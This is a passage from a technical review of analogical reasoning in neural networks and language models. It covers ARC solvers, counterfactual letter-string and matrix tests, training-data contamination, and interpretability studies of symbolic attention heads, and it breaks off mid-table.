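A fixed list of rules helps little with the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), which François Chollet published in 2019, because each task has its own hidden rule for turning one coloured grid into another. In one task every object moves one cell to the right, and in another a green line grows until it meets a red one, turning whenever it hits a wall. According to *First Steps of an Approach to the ARC Challenge* (2021), a task usually gives two to four solved pairs of grids, followed by one or two grids to solve. The solved pairs, which ARC researchers call examples, are the source side of the analogy. The solver has to produce the whole output grid with every cell correct, with no answer options to exploit.

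Jolicoeur-Martineau (2025), in *Less is More*, presents the Tiny Recursive Model, a network with 7 million weights and two layers that starts from scratch, without pretraining. It keeps a current answer y and a working vector z for the question x:

1. The network updates z several times, each time from x, y and z.
2. The same network then updates y from y and z.
3. It repeats these steps up to 16 times or so, and each round starts from the previous round's y and z. During training, the program corrects the weights after every round, so the network learns to improve a flawed answer.

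Each round contains several passes through steps 1 and 2, and only the last pass changes the weights. The model scored 45% on the first version of ARC and 8% on the harder second version, ARC-AGI-2. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the report on an annual competition built around the puzzles, gives the same scores and lists the paper as the first-prize winner in its category. The model's predecessor, the Hierarchical Reasoning Model, had 27 million weights, trained on about 1,000 examples, and scored 40% and 5% on the two versions. An analysis that Jolicoeur-Martineau cites found that repeated correction raised the predecessor's accuracy from 19% to 39%, while its two-network design added only about three points.

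These scores are higher than those of most language models from early 2025, but the strongest language models now score far higher. The small networks are still informative because they are not pretrained, which makes it easier to measure how much data they were trained on.

### Training on the test puzzle alone

Liao and Gu (2025), in *ARC-AGI Without Pretraining*, go further and use no other puzzles. For each puzzle, their system, CompressARC, trains a new network with 76,000 weights on that puzzle's visible grids. It relies on the principle that the shortest description of some data tends to capture the rule behind it. If every output is the input shifted one cell to the right, a description that stores this rule once is shorter than one that stores each output separately, and the rule also fills in the missing grid.

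The program measures length in bits. A cell whose colour the network predicts with probability p costs −log₂ p bits to store. A ten-by-ten grid with ten equally likely colours therefore costs 332 bits, but only about 1.5 bits if the network gives every correct colour a probability of 0.99. CompressARC works as follows:

1. The network turns an array of random numbers into a prediction for every grid in the puzzle, including the missing one.
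2. The program adds up two costs, the bits needed to correct the predictions for the visible grids and the information it had to put into the random numbers. The missing grid costs nothing, whatever it contains.
3. It adjusts the weights and the random numbers to lower the total, 2,000 times in all, which takes about 20 minutes.
4. It reads off the prediction for the missing grid.

CompressARC solved 20% of the evaluation puzzles and 34.75% of the public training puzzles, with two guesses allowed for each. An ordinary image network trained on each puzzle's solved pairs got 0.75% of the evaluation puzzles. The 2021 program in *First Steps of an Approach to the ARC Challenge* searched for short descriptions of the grids without a neural network. It solved 6 of 400 evaluation puzzles, or 1.5%, with learning limited to 30 seconds per puzzle.

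CompressARC is zero-shot by the definition used for the other solvers, since it trains only on the analogy it has to solve. But its design includes a lot of knowledge about ARC. Liao and Gu built the network so that reordering the pairs, swapping colours, or rotating or flipping the grids changes its predictions in the corresponding way. They also added operations suited to the puzzles, such as shifting a pattern by one cell, and used the public training puzzles to help choose the design. These choices supply some of the knowledge that SME gets from hand-written relations.

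### Whether altered copies count

The small recursive networks acquire similar knowledge from data. Their training uses augmentation, which expands a set of about a thousand tasks with altered copies of each, such as recoloured, rotated or flipped versions. ARC grids use ten colours, so if one stays fixed as the background, the other nine can be rearranged in 362,880 ways. Combined with the eight ways to rotate or flip a grid, that makes 2.9 million versions of one task. A thousand copies of each of a thousand tasks would come to a million problems, close to the size of PGM's training set.

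The copies do make a massive problem set if they are counted as practice. The network adjusts its weights on every copy, and the copies are the type of problem it will be tested on, so its score isn't zero-shot. People can learn that a puzzle's colours are arbitrary without solving it in a thousand colour schemes.

A recoloured or rotated copy of a problem has the same rule as the original, so it adds only evidence that colour and orientation don't matter, which CompressARC has built in. Measured by information about rules, PGM is a smaller collection than ARC, because its training problems combine only 29 triples, whereas nearly every ARC task has its own rule. The number of problems is therefore a poor guide to how much a network had to be taught about relations.

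Even the thousand different rules may matter less than they seem to. Liao and Gu cite a test in which the Hierarchical Reasoning Model scored 31% after training only on the test puzzles, compared with 40% after its full training. Most of its score therefore came from fitting the visible pairs of those puzzles, and training on the other tasks added about nine points.

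## How language models do on analogies

Language models don't initially fit either approach, learning from large problem sets or computing over structured representations, because their developers start by supplying neither a set of analogy problems nor a list of entities and relations. But web text contains puzzles, intelligence tests and many analogies, and developers later train many of these models further on problems with known answers. So nobody can say with confidence how many analogy problems a language model has practised on, whereas a researcher can count them for a network trained on PGM or ARC.

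Musker and colleagues argue that if analogical reasoning can emerge from learning to predict the next word, psychological theories that assume special built-in mechanisms for it will need stronger evidence.

### What GPT-3 could do

In 2023, Webb and colleagues published a study comparing GPT-3 with people on four kinds of problem. They used text-davinci-003, a version with 175 billion weights that OpenAI had trained further to respond well to people's requests. OpenAI has since withdrawn it, so the results are historical, but much of the later work responds to them.

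| Task | What the solver does | People | GPT-3 compared with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digit matrices | completes a grid of digits | 40 students | better (odds ratio 1.88 when writing the answer, 6.27 when choosing it) |
| Letter strings | changes one string the way another changed | 57 students | better (odds ratio 1.76) |
| Four-term verbal analogies | chooses the missing word or pair | adults and SAT takers | as good or better on three sets, slightly worse on a fourth |
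| Stories | chooses which of two stories is analogous to a third | 54 students | worse (odds ratio 0.37) |

The odds of a right answer are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong. The odds ratio is GPT-3's odds divided by people's. If people solve a problem half the time, an odds ratio of 1.88 means GPT-3 solves it about 65% of the time, and 6.27 means about 86%. If people solve a story problem 90% of the time, an odds ratio of 0.37 means GPT-3 solves it about 77% of the time.

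The digit matrices were new. Webb and colleagues invented them for the study, using rules like those of Raven's test. Here is an invented example with two rules:

| | | |
|---|---|---|
| 2 8 | 5 1 | 4 5 |
| 3 5 | 6 8 | 5 1 |
| 4 1 | 7 5 | ? |

The left digit rises by one down each column, and the right digits in every row are 8, 1 and 5 in some order, so the answer is 6 8. The researchers typed in each matrix up to the opening bracket of the last cell and let GPT-3 continue the text. GPT-3 received no instructions or worked examples, whereas the students got instructions and one easy example. People made about as many errors on these matrices as other people had made on Raven's test, which suggests that the two tests require similar reasoning, apart from their perceptual demands.

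GPT-3 also tended to do poorly on the same problems as the students. Both did worse when a matrix had a progression rule or several different rules. Across 41 types of letter-string problem, the correlation between their scores was 0.70. The correlation was weaker for the matrices, at 0.39, and some students beat GPT-3 easily, including one who got every matrix right.

GPT-3 failed most clearly on story analogies, where it had to choose which of two stories matched an original. Both stories contained the same events, but only one had the same causes as the original. When the characters and settings differed from the original's, GPT-3 was not clearly better than guessing. GPT-4 did better in an early test.

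Webb and colleagues also gave GPT-3 a problem from a classic experiment, in which a doctor has to destroy a tumour with rays, but a ray strong enough to do it would also destroy the healthy tissue in its path. The standard solution is to aim several weak rays at the tumour from different directions. GPT-3 found this solution only after reading a story about a general who splits up his army to attack a fortress along several roads. It could also say which parts of the two stories correspond. It did much worse on a problem about moving gumballs between bowls with household objects. It could match the problem to a helpful story, but it proposed contraptions that made no mechanical sense.

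De Varda, Saponaro and Marelli (2025) repeated three of the experiments with Mixtral, whose weights anyone can download, and confirmed the direction and statistical significance of the effects on the digit matrices. The original findings therefore don't depend on a peculiarity of a model that nobody can now inspect.

### Scrambling the alphabet

A number of web pages discuss letter-string problems, as Webb and colleagues told their reviewers. Hodel and West (2024), in *Response*, argued that nobody can call GPT-3's success zero-shot without showing that the training text lacked both these problems and close variants of them. They conceded that this is nearly impossible to show, but didn't accept that the difficulty justified making the claim.

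They also changed the problems so that familiar sequences would help less. The prompt gave a fictional alphabet that began x y l k w b f z t n j r q a. A problem might change x y l k to x y l b and ask for the same change to t n j r. In this alphabet b comes two places after k, so the answer is t n j a.

On the version with both a scrambled alphabet and steps of two letters, GPT-3 scored below 10% on four of the six types of change, while 121 undergraduates did about as well as on the original problems. GPT-3 still did well only at removing a repeated letter and sorting the letters, where the answer uses letters already in the question.

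Hodel and West also proposed an explanation for GPT-3's human-like pattern of errors. People find complex problems hard, so they may write down fewer solutions to them, and a model that learns from their text would then have fewer to copy.

Melanie Mitchell, who had built Copycat with Hofstadter, and Martha Lewis ran a similar test in *Using Counterfactual Tasks to Evaluate the Generality of Analogical Reasoning*. Their broader follow-up, *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024), used alphabets with 2, 5, 10 or 20 letters moved, or with letters replaced by other symbols. On the simplest problems, averaged over all the alphabets, people scored 75.4%, GPT-3 48.8% and GPT-4 45.2%. People's accuracy hardly changed from one alphabet to another, while the models' fell, most of all with symbols. The gap was smaller on harder problems because everyone did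 badly. When the target differed from the source in three further ways, such as reversed order or doubled letters, people scored 26.0% and GPT-4 19.5%.

Lewis and Mitchell also altered the digit matrices. In one version they put the blank in a random cell instead of the last one, and in another they replaced the digits with symbols. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| | Original | Blank in a random cell | Symbols for digits |
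|---|---|---|---|
| People | 71.5 | 77.1 | 70.4 |
| GPT-3.5 | 81.3 | 48.0 | 79.0 |
| GPT-4 | 81.0 | 47.7 | 79.2 |

Using symbols instead of digits made little difference, so the models weren't relying on memories of particular digits. The position of the blank made a large difference, even though GPT-4 always identified that position correctly when asked. One possible reason is that language models are trained to predict the next piece of text, and the answer comes next only when the blank is in the last cell. A solver that had worked out the rules of the rows and columns should be able to fill in any cell.

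The story results were also fragile. In Webb and colleagues' own data, GPT-4 picked the analogous story in 16 of 18 problems when that story came first and in 11 of 18 when it came second.

### Was counting the obstacle?

Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2025) replied in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models* that a scrambled alphabet tests counting as well as analogy. The solver has to count how far apart two letters are in an unfamiliar list, and language models of that time were bad at counting. GPT-4 correctly identified the distance between two letters of the scrambled alphabet only 10.8% of the time.

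They then gave GPT-4 the ability to write and run programs. One problem changed q a h v to q a h m and asked for the same change to k w b f:

1. GPT-4 wrote a short program to look up each letter's position in the alphabet. This turned the first string into 12, 13, 14, 15 and the second into 12, 13, 14, 17.
2. It concluded that the last letter moves forward by two places and the others stay the same.
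3. It ran another program to find the letter two places after f, and answered k w b t.

GPT-4 scored 21.7% without code. With code it did about as well as people, although the researchers had not told it to use code or look at positions. When they told the same system not to use code, its score fell to 22.5%. Reasoning in words before answering improved GPT-4's performance, but not enough to match people.

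In Webb, Holyoak and Lu's 2024 preprint of the reply, GPT-4 with code got 70 of 120 problems right (58%). It got none of the 20 problems that involved repairing a faulty sequence, but in 16 it followed a different rule that also fitted the example. Sorting problems have the same ambiguity. If x k l y w becomes x y l k w, the rule could be to sort the letters or to swap the second and fourth. Given h r q a j, sorting gives j r q a h and swapping gives h a q r j, but the researchers counted only the first as correct.

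The counting explanation has some support but doesn't cover everything. Lewis and Mitchell had found that the models could usually name the letter before or after a given one in the fictional alphabet. Naming a neighbour is easier than measuring a distance, so both results can be right, but theirs makes it harder to attribute failures on problems with steps of one letter to counting. Counting also doesn't obviously explain the trouble with the moved blank, and the reply dealt only with letter strings.

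Whether using code counts as cheating depends on what the test is for. Code turned an unfamiliar problem into a familiar one about numbers. Webb and colleagues consider this a form of re-representation, which people also use when they recast a strange problem as one they know. But the people in the study solved the problems without a program. The result shows that GPT-4 could find the rule once it had the positions but couldn't get the positions on its own.

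### The same test on newer models

Long, Xu and Parhi (2026), in *Alphabet-Sequence Analogical Reasoning Across Large Language Models*, gave the scrambled-alphabet problems to five newer models. The paper describes different amounts of reasoning before the answer, but no code execution. Each model attempted 600 problems with steps of one letter and 600 with steps of two.

| Model | One letter apart (%) | Two letters apart (%) |
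|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning effort | 99.17 | 97.33 |
| Kimi-K3 | 90.50 | 85.33 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 80.67 | 76.00 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 64.33 | 62.67 |
| GLM-5.3 | 58.67 | 29.50 |
| People, in Webb and colleagues' 2025 study | | 51.5 |

GPT-5.4 has nearly solved the test that was meant to expose the limits of language models. Its performance depends on how much it reasons, and with low reasoning effort it scored 89.33% on the easier version. Scores still vary widely among models, and GLM-5.3 does worse than people on the harder version. Some of this variation may come from differences in how much computation each model used per problem, which Long and colleagues didn't control for.

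More generous marking would raise the human score. In Lewis and Mitchell's data, 39% of people's errors followed a valid alternative rule. If that share also applied here, people would have given a defensible answer about 70% of the time. More generous marking may also raise some models' scores. On the harder version, three of the five models did worst at repairing a faulty sequence, with scores as low as 3%, and GPT-4's answers on this task had usually followed another valid rule. Long and colleagues didn't check whether the wrong answers followed a valid alternative rule.

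The test also serves its original purpose less well now. Hodel and West scrambled the alphabet in 2023 to avoid anything in the training text, but the problems have since been available online, and Long and colleagues used a single alphabet, so a model from 2026 may have been trained on them. Using a new alphabet for every problem would avoid this with little extra work.

### Matrix problems as text and as pictures

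Most tests of language models on matrix problems present the problems as text. A panel showing a medium-sized dark pentagon becomes a few numbers, such as 5 for the shape, 3 for the size and 7 for the shade. The text supplies the entities and attributes, so the model only has to find the relations. In *I-RAVEN-X*, Camposampiero, Hersche and colleagues (2025) call this an assumption of oracle perception.

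They made I-RAVEN harder, still as text, by using ten panels per row instead of three and allowing attributes up to 1,000 values instead of ten. They tested two ordinary language models and several reasoning models, which write out long chains of intermediate steps before answering. The table gives the percentage of whole problems solved and, for attributes governed by an arithmetic rule, the percentage predicted correctly.

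| Model | I-RAVEN, problems | I-RAVEN, arithmetic | I-RAVEN-X, problems | I-RAVEN-X, arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 70B | 85.0 | 45.0 | 74.2 | 0.4 |
| GPT-4 | 93.2 | 73.6 | 76.6 | 8.4 |
| o3-mini, high effort (reasoning) | 92.6 | 86.1 | 80.6 | 60.1 |
| DeepSeek R1 (reasoning) | 80.6 | 74.8 | 82.8 | 65.8 |

On average, accuracy on arithmetic fell from 59.3% to 4.4% for the ordinary models and from 80.5% to 63.0% for the reasoning models. The ordinary models also had more help than the reasoning models, which got one prompt per problem. GPT-4's scores come from 21 prompts per problem, which covered the attributes separately and several times over. With seven prompts that kept the attributes together, it solved 74.8% of the original problems instead of 93.2%.

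Camposampiero and colleagues then tested the models without assuming perfect perception. They added ten irrelevant attributes to each panel and replaced exact values with probabilities, so that the true value might have a probability of only 0.51. Either change alone lowered o3-mini's accuracy by between 5 and 11 percentage points. Together they lowered it from 81.0% to 17.0%, and DeepSeek R1's from 82.8% to 23.2%, where guessing gives 12.5%. Zhang and colleagues' neuro-symbolic solver was designed to combine such uncertain estimates, though it also had the list of possible rules. These reasoning models date from early 2025, and newer ones may do better.

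Problems presented as images test the perceptual work that text versions leave out. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) tested ten models from 2025 on 140 RAVEN problems as images and 200 new matrix problems as text. The scores below are for problems with eight options.

| | Text (%) | Images (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.0 | 27.9 |
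| Claude Sonnet 4 | 56.0 | 22.1 |
| Grok 4 Fast | 69.0 | 10.0 |
| People | 43.0 | 84.4 |

The best model on the images, Qwen3-VL-235B, scored 49%. The models sometimes described things that weren't there, such as a panel with all nine positions filled. Hints about which patterns to look for made no significant difference.

The text and image results aren't cleanly comparable because the problems differ. The text problems used strings of characters with rules about such things as the number of vowels or whether the characters are in order, rather than RAVEN problems put into words. The human figures come from nine people for the text and from Zhang and colleagues' practised students for the images. Haznitrama and colleagues give the image figure as 81.4%, but the original paper has 84.41%. Even so, the models and people have opposite strengths, and a text score is clearly weak evidence of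 whether a model could solve the problem from a picture.

### Zero-shot reasoning or massive practice

Two interpretations fit most of these results. One is that a language model computes analogies it has never practised, as SME does, except that it also works out the relations itself. The other is that pretraining and later training amount to a very large set of practice problems, so the models learn analogies from practice, as the Wild Relation Network does.

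Some evidence counts against the simplest version of the practice explanation, that the models only repeat answers they have read. The digit matrices didn't exist before Webb and colleagues made them. In their 2024 preprint, they also tested GPT-4 with code on a second, previously unpublished scrambled alphabet, and it did about as well as on the first. Without code, an older GPT-4 whose training text ended before Hodel and West posted their problems scored about the same as a newer one.

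Musker and colleagues wrote problems to test more flexible reasoning. In one, horse is paired with four asterisks, ant with six exclamation marks and chicken with two exclamation marks, and the solver has to complete the pair for human. The answer is two asterisks, because the number of symbols gives the number of legs and the kind of symbol shows whether the animal is a mammal. The best models matched people on these problems and beat them when a problem combined several features. In related problems, though, reordering the lines or adding an irrelevant one hurt the models' performance more than people's. Musker and colleagues conclude that language models may show how analogy could arise from general learning but probably don't show how it works in people.

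This evidence does not rule out a subtler version of the practice explanation. A model could learn the general form of such puzzles from many examples and apply it to new ones, as the networks trained on PGM do with new pairings of familiar rules. It would then do best in familiar formats and worse when the format changes, as happened with the scrambled alphabet and the moved blank.

This is easy to believe given how much text GPT-3 was trained on. If one token in every 100,000 belonged to some kind of analogy problem, its 400 billion training tokens would include 4 million such tokens, or 80,000 problems of 50 tokens each, slightly more than RAVEN contains. Nobody knows the real share, and it could be far smaller.

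Later training adds to the uncertainty. Developers reward reasoning models for right answers on large numbers of problems, often in mathematics and programming. These models' biggest advantage on I-RAVEN-X was in arithmetic, so practice at arithmetic could explain much of it without any improvement in analogy. Camposampiero and colleagues also warn that the original I-RAVEN problems and their solutions are online and may have entered either stage of training. A model trained on those problems would not be solving them zero-shot under any definition that excludes prior training on the task.

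The most direct way to test whether models need practice on these problem types would be to train the same model twice, once on everything and once with all matrix, letter-string and four-term problems removed from both the text and the later exercises. If the second model scored about as well as the first, the practice would be unnecessary. Li ran a small version of this test by deleting one rule from I-RAVEN. With a model whose entire training data is public, researchers could instead count the near matches for each test problem and see whether accuracy rises with the count, which would take less computing. Mixtral's published weights don't help with this, because the training text can't be read from them. Developers of the strongest commercial models would have to disclose what kinds of problem they used in the later stages of training.

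Until someone does this, the GPT-3 and GPT-4 results are best read as showing a real but format-dependent ability to find relations in new material. GPT-5.4's near-perfect score is stronger evidence of ability but weaker evidence of zero-shot reasoning, because less is known about its training data.

People bring years of general experience to these problems too. According to *Can large language models generalize analogy solving like children can* (2026), adults easily carry an analogy into a new domain, and even children seem able to do so when the domains have a similar structure. They do this after encountering far less language than a model is trained on. Someone who read 250 words a minute for eight hours a day would read about 880 million words in 20 years, or a little over a billion tokens. GPT-3's training text was more than 300 times as long. This comparison counts only language,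 and people also learn from seeing and handling things.

Webb and colleagues accept that this rules out language models as an account of how children learn to reason by analogy. They also call the models' ability "fundamentally parasitic on natural human intelligence", because it comes from learning to predict text written by people who could already make analogies.

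## How trained networks represent relations internally

Several internal procedures could produce the same answers, so test scores can't show whether a language model computes over anything like a structured representation. If a model's weights are public, researchers can look for the procedure itself by recording the numbers the network computes while producing an answer, changing some of them and seeing whether the answer changes. One sign of structure would be an internal state that stands for a role, such as "the item that repeats", regardless of which item fills it.

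### Attention heads and patching

A transformer keeps a vector for each token, and each of its layers adds to that vector instead of overwriting it. *Attention heads* move information between tokens. At each token, a head computes a query vector and compares it, by inner product, with a key vector for that token and every earlier one. The better a key matches, the more of its token's value vector the head copies to the current position.

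Researchers often use *activation patching* to find out what a head does. They run the network on two prompts, copy the head's output from one run into the other, and check whether the answer changes as expected. A simpler method is to train a *probe*, a small classifier that tries to read a piece of information from the network's internal vectors. Sawant and Krejčí (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, point out that a successful probe shows only that the information is there, not that the network uses it.

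### One ABA problem inside a language model

Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, studied Llama-3.1 70B, a model from Meta with 80 layers of 64 heads each. They gave it rows of arbitrary word fragments that followed one of two rules, ABA or ABB:

| | | |
|---|---|---|
| iac | ilege | iac |
| ptest | yi | ptest |
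| ks | ixe | ? |

The answer is ks. The two finished rows are the source and the last row is the target. The model got 95% of such problems right, and it can't have relied on associations from its training text because the researchers picked the fragments at random.

They propose that the model solves the problem in three stages:

1. In the early layers, *symbol abstraction heads* work on the third fragment of each finished row. The query for the second iac matches the key of the first one. The value that the head copies mostly records where in the row the match was, not which fragment it was. The output is therefore nearly the same for iac and ptest, and amounts to the label A.
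2. In the middle layers, *symbolic induction heads* work at the end of the prompt. They draw on the third position of both finished rows, where the label is A, and predict that an A comes next.
3. In the late layers, *retrieval heads* match this predicted A with the first position of the last row and copy the fragment they find there, ks, to the output.

The last stage works only if the vector for ks also carries the label A. Yang and colleagues assume it does, based on earlier work on how language models link items in a prompt.

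The first stage resembles the relational bottleneck, which some researchers build into networks on purpose, but nobody built it into Llama.

### Testing the three stages

For the main patching test, the researchers used a second prompt with the same fragments in a different order: ilege iac iac, then yi ptest ptest, then ixe ks. This prompt follows ABB, and its answer is also ks. A head that represents only fragments should behave the same way in both runs, but a head that represents variables should not. If the researchers copy the label B from the second run into the first, the model should start to favour ixe, the answer ABB would give for the first prompt.

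They measured the effect of a patch as

s = [L′(ixe) − L′(ks)] − [L(ixe) − L(ks)]

where L is the score the model gives a fragment before the patch and L′ its score afterwards. Suppose ks scores 15 and ixe 12 before the patch, and they score 14 and 13 after it. Then s = (13 − 14) − (12 − 15) = 2, so the patch has moved the model towards ixe. To find retrieval heads, the researchers used two prompts with the same rule but swapped the two fragments in the last row.

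A fairly small set of heads had a significant effect, and they were in the expected layers and positions. Their attention patterns also matched the proposal. For example, symbol abstraction heads linked the third fragment to the first in ABA rows and to the second in ABB rows.

The researchers then switched heads off, starting with those that had the largest effect. The probability of the right answer quickly fell to zero for all three types. When they instead switched off the heads with the smallest effect in the same layers, they had to disable almost all the heads in the model to get the same result.

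But the variables aren't perfectly abstract. Yang and colleagues compared the heads' outputs across many prompts and measured how well the similarities matched two patterns, one in which only the variable matters and one in which only the fragment does.

| Type of head | Correlation with the variable pattern | Correlation with the fragment pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Symbol abstraction | 0.56 | 0.24 |
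| Symbolic induction | 0.69 | 0.03 |
| Retrieval | 0.11 | 0.35 |

The outputs of symbol abstraction heads still contain some information about the particular fragments. But a probe trained to tell ABA from ABB on one set of fragments was more than 98% accurate on a completely different set, so part of each output represents the rule independently of the fragments.

Yang and colleagues repeated the patching tests on twelve other models. All the Gemma-2, Qwen2.5 and Llama-3.1 models solved the problems almost perfectly when given ten finished rows, and all had the three types of head. The four GPT-2 models, which date from 2019, did poorly and had few or no symbol abstraction heads.

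The same three stages also appeared, in the same order, when Llama solved letter-string problems and four-term verbal analogies. But the heads that mattered for verbal analogies were often different, so the model doesn't seem to have a single mechanism for every analogy.

Wessel, in *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit*, traced the three stages in three model families while varying the number of finished rows. The heads already had an effect when accuracy was low, and a single head's effect grew up to eightfold as the number of rows rose from one to ten. With one finished row, accuracy was 17%, but patching in activity from prompts with more rows raised it to 88%. The mechanism is therefore already in the weights, and extra rows mainly activate it more strongly.

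### Finding a relation and applying it

A model cannot solve word analogies just by testing for repetition, because the relation comes from what it has learned about the world. Lee, Song and colleagues (2025), in *The Curious Case of Analogies*, used problems such as "*Persuasion* is to Jane Austen as *1984* is to", where the answer is George Orwell. They kept only problems where the model could state both facts when asked directly, and dropped any it could solve without the first pair.

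Each model's internal vectors were compared on 500 problems it got right and 500 it got wrong. In both groups, the vectors for "Jane Austen" and "*1984*" contained facts about the author and the book. The relation, "author of", was much easier to read from the vectors when the model answered correctly.

The researchers tried two ways to correct wrong answers. They began by replacing the first pair with one that had the same relation and that the model had handled correctly. If the answer was still wrong, they copied the vector for the second term (Jane Austen) to the word "as", which links the two halves of the problem.

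| Wrong answers repaired (%) | Gemma-7B | Qwen2.5-14B | Llama-2-13B |
|---|---|---|---|
| By a new first pair | 38.4 | 35.6 | 32.3 |
| By patching, of those left | 38.1 | 30.5 | 25.9 |
| In total | 61.9 | 55.3 | 49.8 |

The patching results suggest that a model can find a relation and still fail to apply it to the new item. People mostly have trouble finding the relation, according to earlier research that Lee and colleagues cite. The patching figures are somewhat inflated because the researchers tried many combinations of layers and reported the best one. Both repairs covered only three relations.

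In a separate test on stories, Lee and colleagues found something like a mapping between the words of two stories. They counted the pairs of words, one from each story, whose vectors were each other's closest match, such as water and air, or house and lungs. When a model picked the right story, that story shared more of these pairs with the original than the distractor did, but when the model picked the distractor, the distractor often shared more. They didn't patch these pairs, so the matches may accompany the right answer without causing it.

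### When a network learns variables

Llama's training text is too large and varied to determine which part of it produced these heads. In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, Li and Webb (2026) therefore trained networks from scratch on only the ABA and ABB rules. Each problem has one complete row and the first two tokens of the next. For example, the answer to tok7 tok3 tok7 tok9 tok4 is tok9, by the ABA rule.

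One study's main network was a transformer with the same design as the smallest GPT-2 model. Three attention heads in its first layer became symbol abstraction heads. Its later layers transformed the vector at the last position in a way that depended on the rule, which moved the correct token into the part of the vector that determines the answer. The network did this without developing symbolic induction or retrieval heads.

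To test for variables in many networks, Li and Webb used a measure they call the *flip rate*:

1. They average the network's internal vectors at the third token over 1,000 ABA problems, and again over 1,000 ABB problems made from the same tokens. The two averages differ only because of the rule.
2. In a new ABA problem, they subtract the ABA average at that position and add the ABB average, in every layer. For a new ABB problem they do the reverse.
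3. The problem counts as flipped if the network now gives exactly the answer that the other rule requires, which is tok4 in the example.

The flip rate is the percentage of problems that flip. If it is high, the network represents the rule the same way whatever the tokens are, and uses that representation to answer. A network with a low flip rate may still answer correctly, but by some other method.

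Li and Webb varied the diversity of the training data in four ways.

| What varied | Little diversity | More diversity |
|---|---|---|
| Number of different training problems | 200: near 0% | 100,000 or more: 100% |
| Number of tokens in the vocabulary | 50: 0%; 100: 5% | 500 or more: near 100% |
| Number of rules, with 100 tokens | 2: 5% | 10: 95% |
| Share of tokens that always play the same role | all: near 0% | none: 98% |

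The networks in the first row trained on few problems, memorised them and couldn't solve new ones. In the last row, some tokens appeared only as A in training and the rest only as B, so a network didn't have to notice which token repeats. It could learn which tokens are As and check whether the third token is one of them. These networks solved new problems of the same kind almost perfectly, but those with a 100-token vocabulary failed when Li and Webb swapped the roles of the tokens, so they had learned this shortcut. With a larger vocabulary, networks passed this test even if every token had a fixed role in training.

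The comparison between two rules and ten also changed the length of the patterns. The ten rules were patterns of five tokens, such as ABCBA, while the original two have three. The extra length alone might have made shortcuts harder.

Li and Webb measured the flip rates for different vocabulary sizes when each network first reached 95% accuracy. With only 50 or 100 tokens, the rate rose sharply when training continued long after that point. The networks first found a solution based on token statistics and only later switched to variables. A much smaller transformer, with 0.5 million weights instead of 86 million, had a flip rate of 96% as soon as it became accurate, even with 50 tokens. Li and Webb suggest that it lacked the capacity for the statistical solution.

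### Does the architecture matter?

Attention seems well suited to forming variables, because it compares tokens by inner product and keeps the vectors it compares separate from those it copies. Li and Webb removed features like these one at a time, and the flip rate stayed between about 90% and 100%. They then trained a network without attention, which receives the whole problem as one long vector, and its flip rate was 100% in all five runs. It took about 40,000 training steps to reach its best accuracy, compared with 20,000 for the transformer. At 24 problems per step, that is roughly 960,000 problems instead of 480,000.

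They conclude that diverse data, not architecture, is the main reason networks develop variables. The experiment supports this only for plentiful data, because all the networks trained on five million problems with 10,000 tokens, the condition with the most data. Architecture might matter far more when data are scarce, as it did when the Emergent Symbol Binding Network beat a transformer on similar patterns after training on small problem sets.

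Li and Webb found similar effects in a second task, in which the network must link names to descriptions. For example, after "Alice friendly Bob tall Bob", the answer is "tall". The flip rate fell from 100% to 44% when every token had a fixed role, and a network without attention again reached 100%.

The rules in these experiments are much smaller than those of a Raven matrix, and the networks reproduced only the first of the three stages found in Llama. Li and Webb suspect that the other two need more varied rules, but they haven't tested this. They also don't know how the network without attention represents its variables. *Emergence of symbolic abstraction heads for in-context learning in large language models* (2025) reports that a two-layer language model can learn an abstract template from sequences that follow it, so forming variables doesn't seem to require a large network.

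### Relations as arrangements of vectors

Differences between word vectors sometimes capture a relation, as in king − man + woman. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) explains why this can happen inside trained networks. Suppose a network represents a sequence of three digits as a sum with one part for each digit in its position:

v(x₁ x₂ x₃) = p₁(x₁) + p₂(x₂) + p₃(x₃)

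If a network's vector v for a sequence is the sum of one part for each digit in its position, then v(2 1 7) − v(3 1 0) + v(3 5 0) equals v(2 5 7), because the parts for the 3, the 1 and the 0 cancel. In an experiment with trained networks, the vector nearest to such a sum belonged to the correct sequence 99.2% of the time. A vector of this form records which item fills which role, as a structured representation does.

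The vector differences needn't point the same way when the two sides of an analogy are far apart in meaning. In *How Relations Impose Embedding-Space Structure*, Cowley, Lau and colleagues (2026) compared how Gemma-2 2B represents words for states of water and temperatures in degrees Celsius. The step from "icy water" to "boiling water" corresponds to the step from 1 °C to 100 °C, but the average cosine between corresponding steps was only 0.07, so their directions were almost unrelated.

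The researchers then compared every step with every other step on the same side, and tested whether steps that are similar among the water words correspond to steps that are similar among the temperatures. The correlation between the two sets of similarities was 0.62, compared with an average of 0.31 when they shuffled the pairing of words with temperatures. The two sides are therefore arranged similarly, even though they lie in different parts of the vector space.

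They found the same for three common metaphors, including argument as war, where *attack* corresponds to *criticise* and *surrender* to *concede*. The texts they used to obtain these vectors mentioned attacks only in the literal sense. But the result for another of these metaphors, ideas as food, was no longer significant in one layer after they removed one unreliable pair. Only two of ten comparisons between professions, such as doctor, patient and clinic with lawyer, client and law firm, did better than chance.

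Cowley and colleagues chose all the pairings in advance, so the result doesn't show that the model can find a mapping by itself. They also say they haven't shown that the model uses these arrangements.

### What a probe finds and what the model answers

*When Models Know More Than They Say* (McGovern, Craig and colleagues, 2026) compared probes with prompting on two ranking tasks. In one, the right candidates are stories that illustrate the same proverb as a given story. In the other, they are passages from Augustine's Latin sermons that parallel a given line in form and meaning. The researchers trained probes on the internal vectors of small Llama 3 models, and separately prompted models to rank the candidates. They scored the rankings by mean average precision, which is 1 if every right candidate ranks above every wrong one.

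| | Llama, probe | Llama, prompted | GPT-5.2, prompted | Claude Opus 4.5, prompted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parallel lines in sermons | 0.93 | 0.18 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
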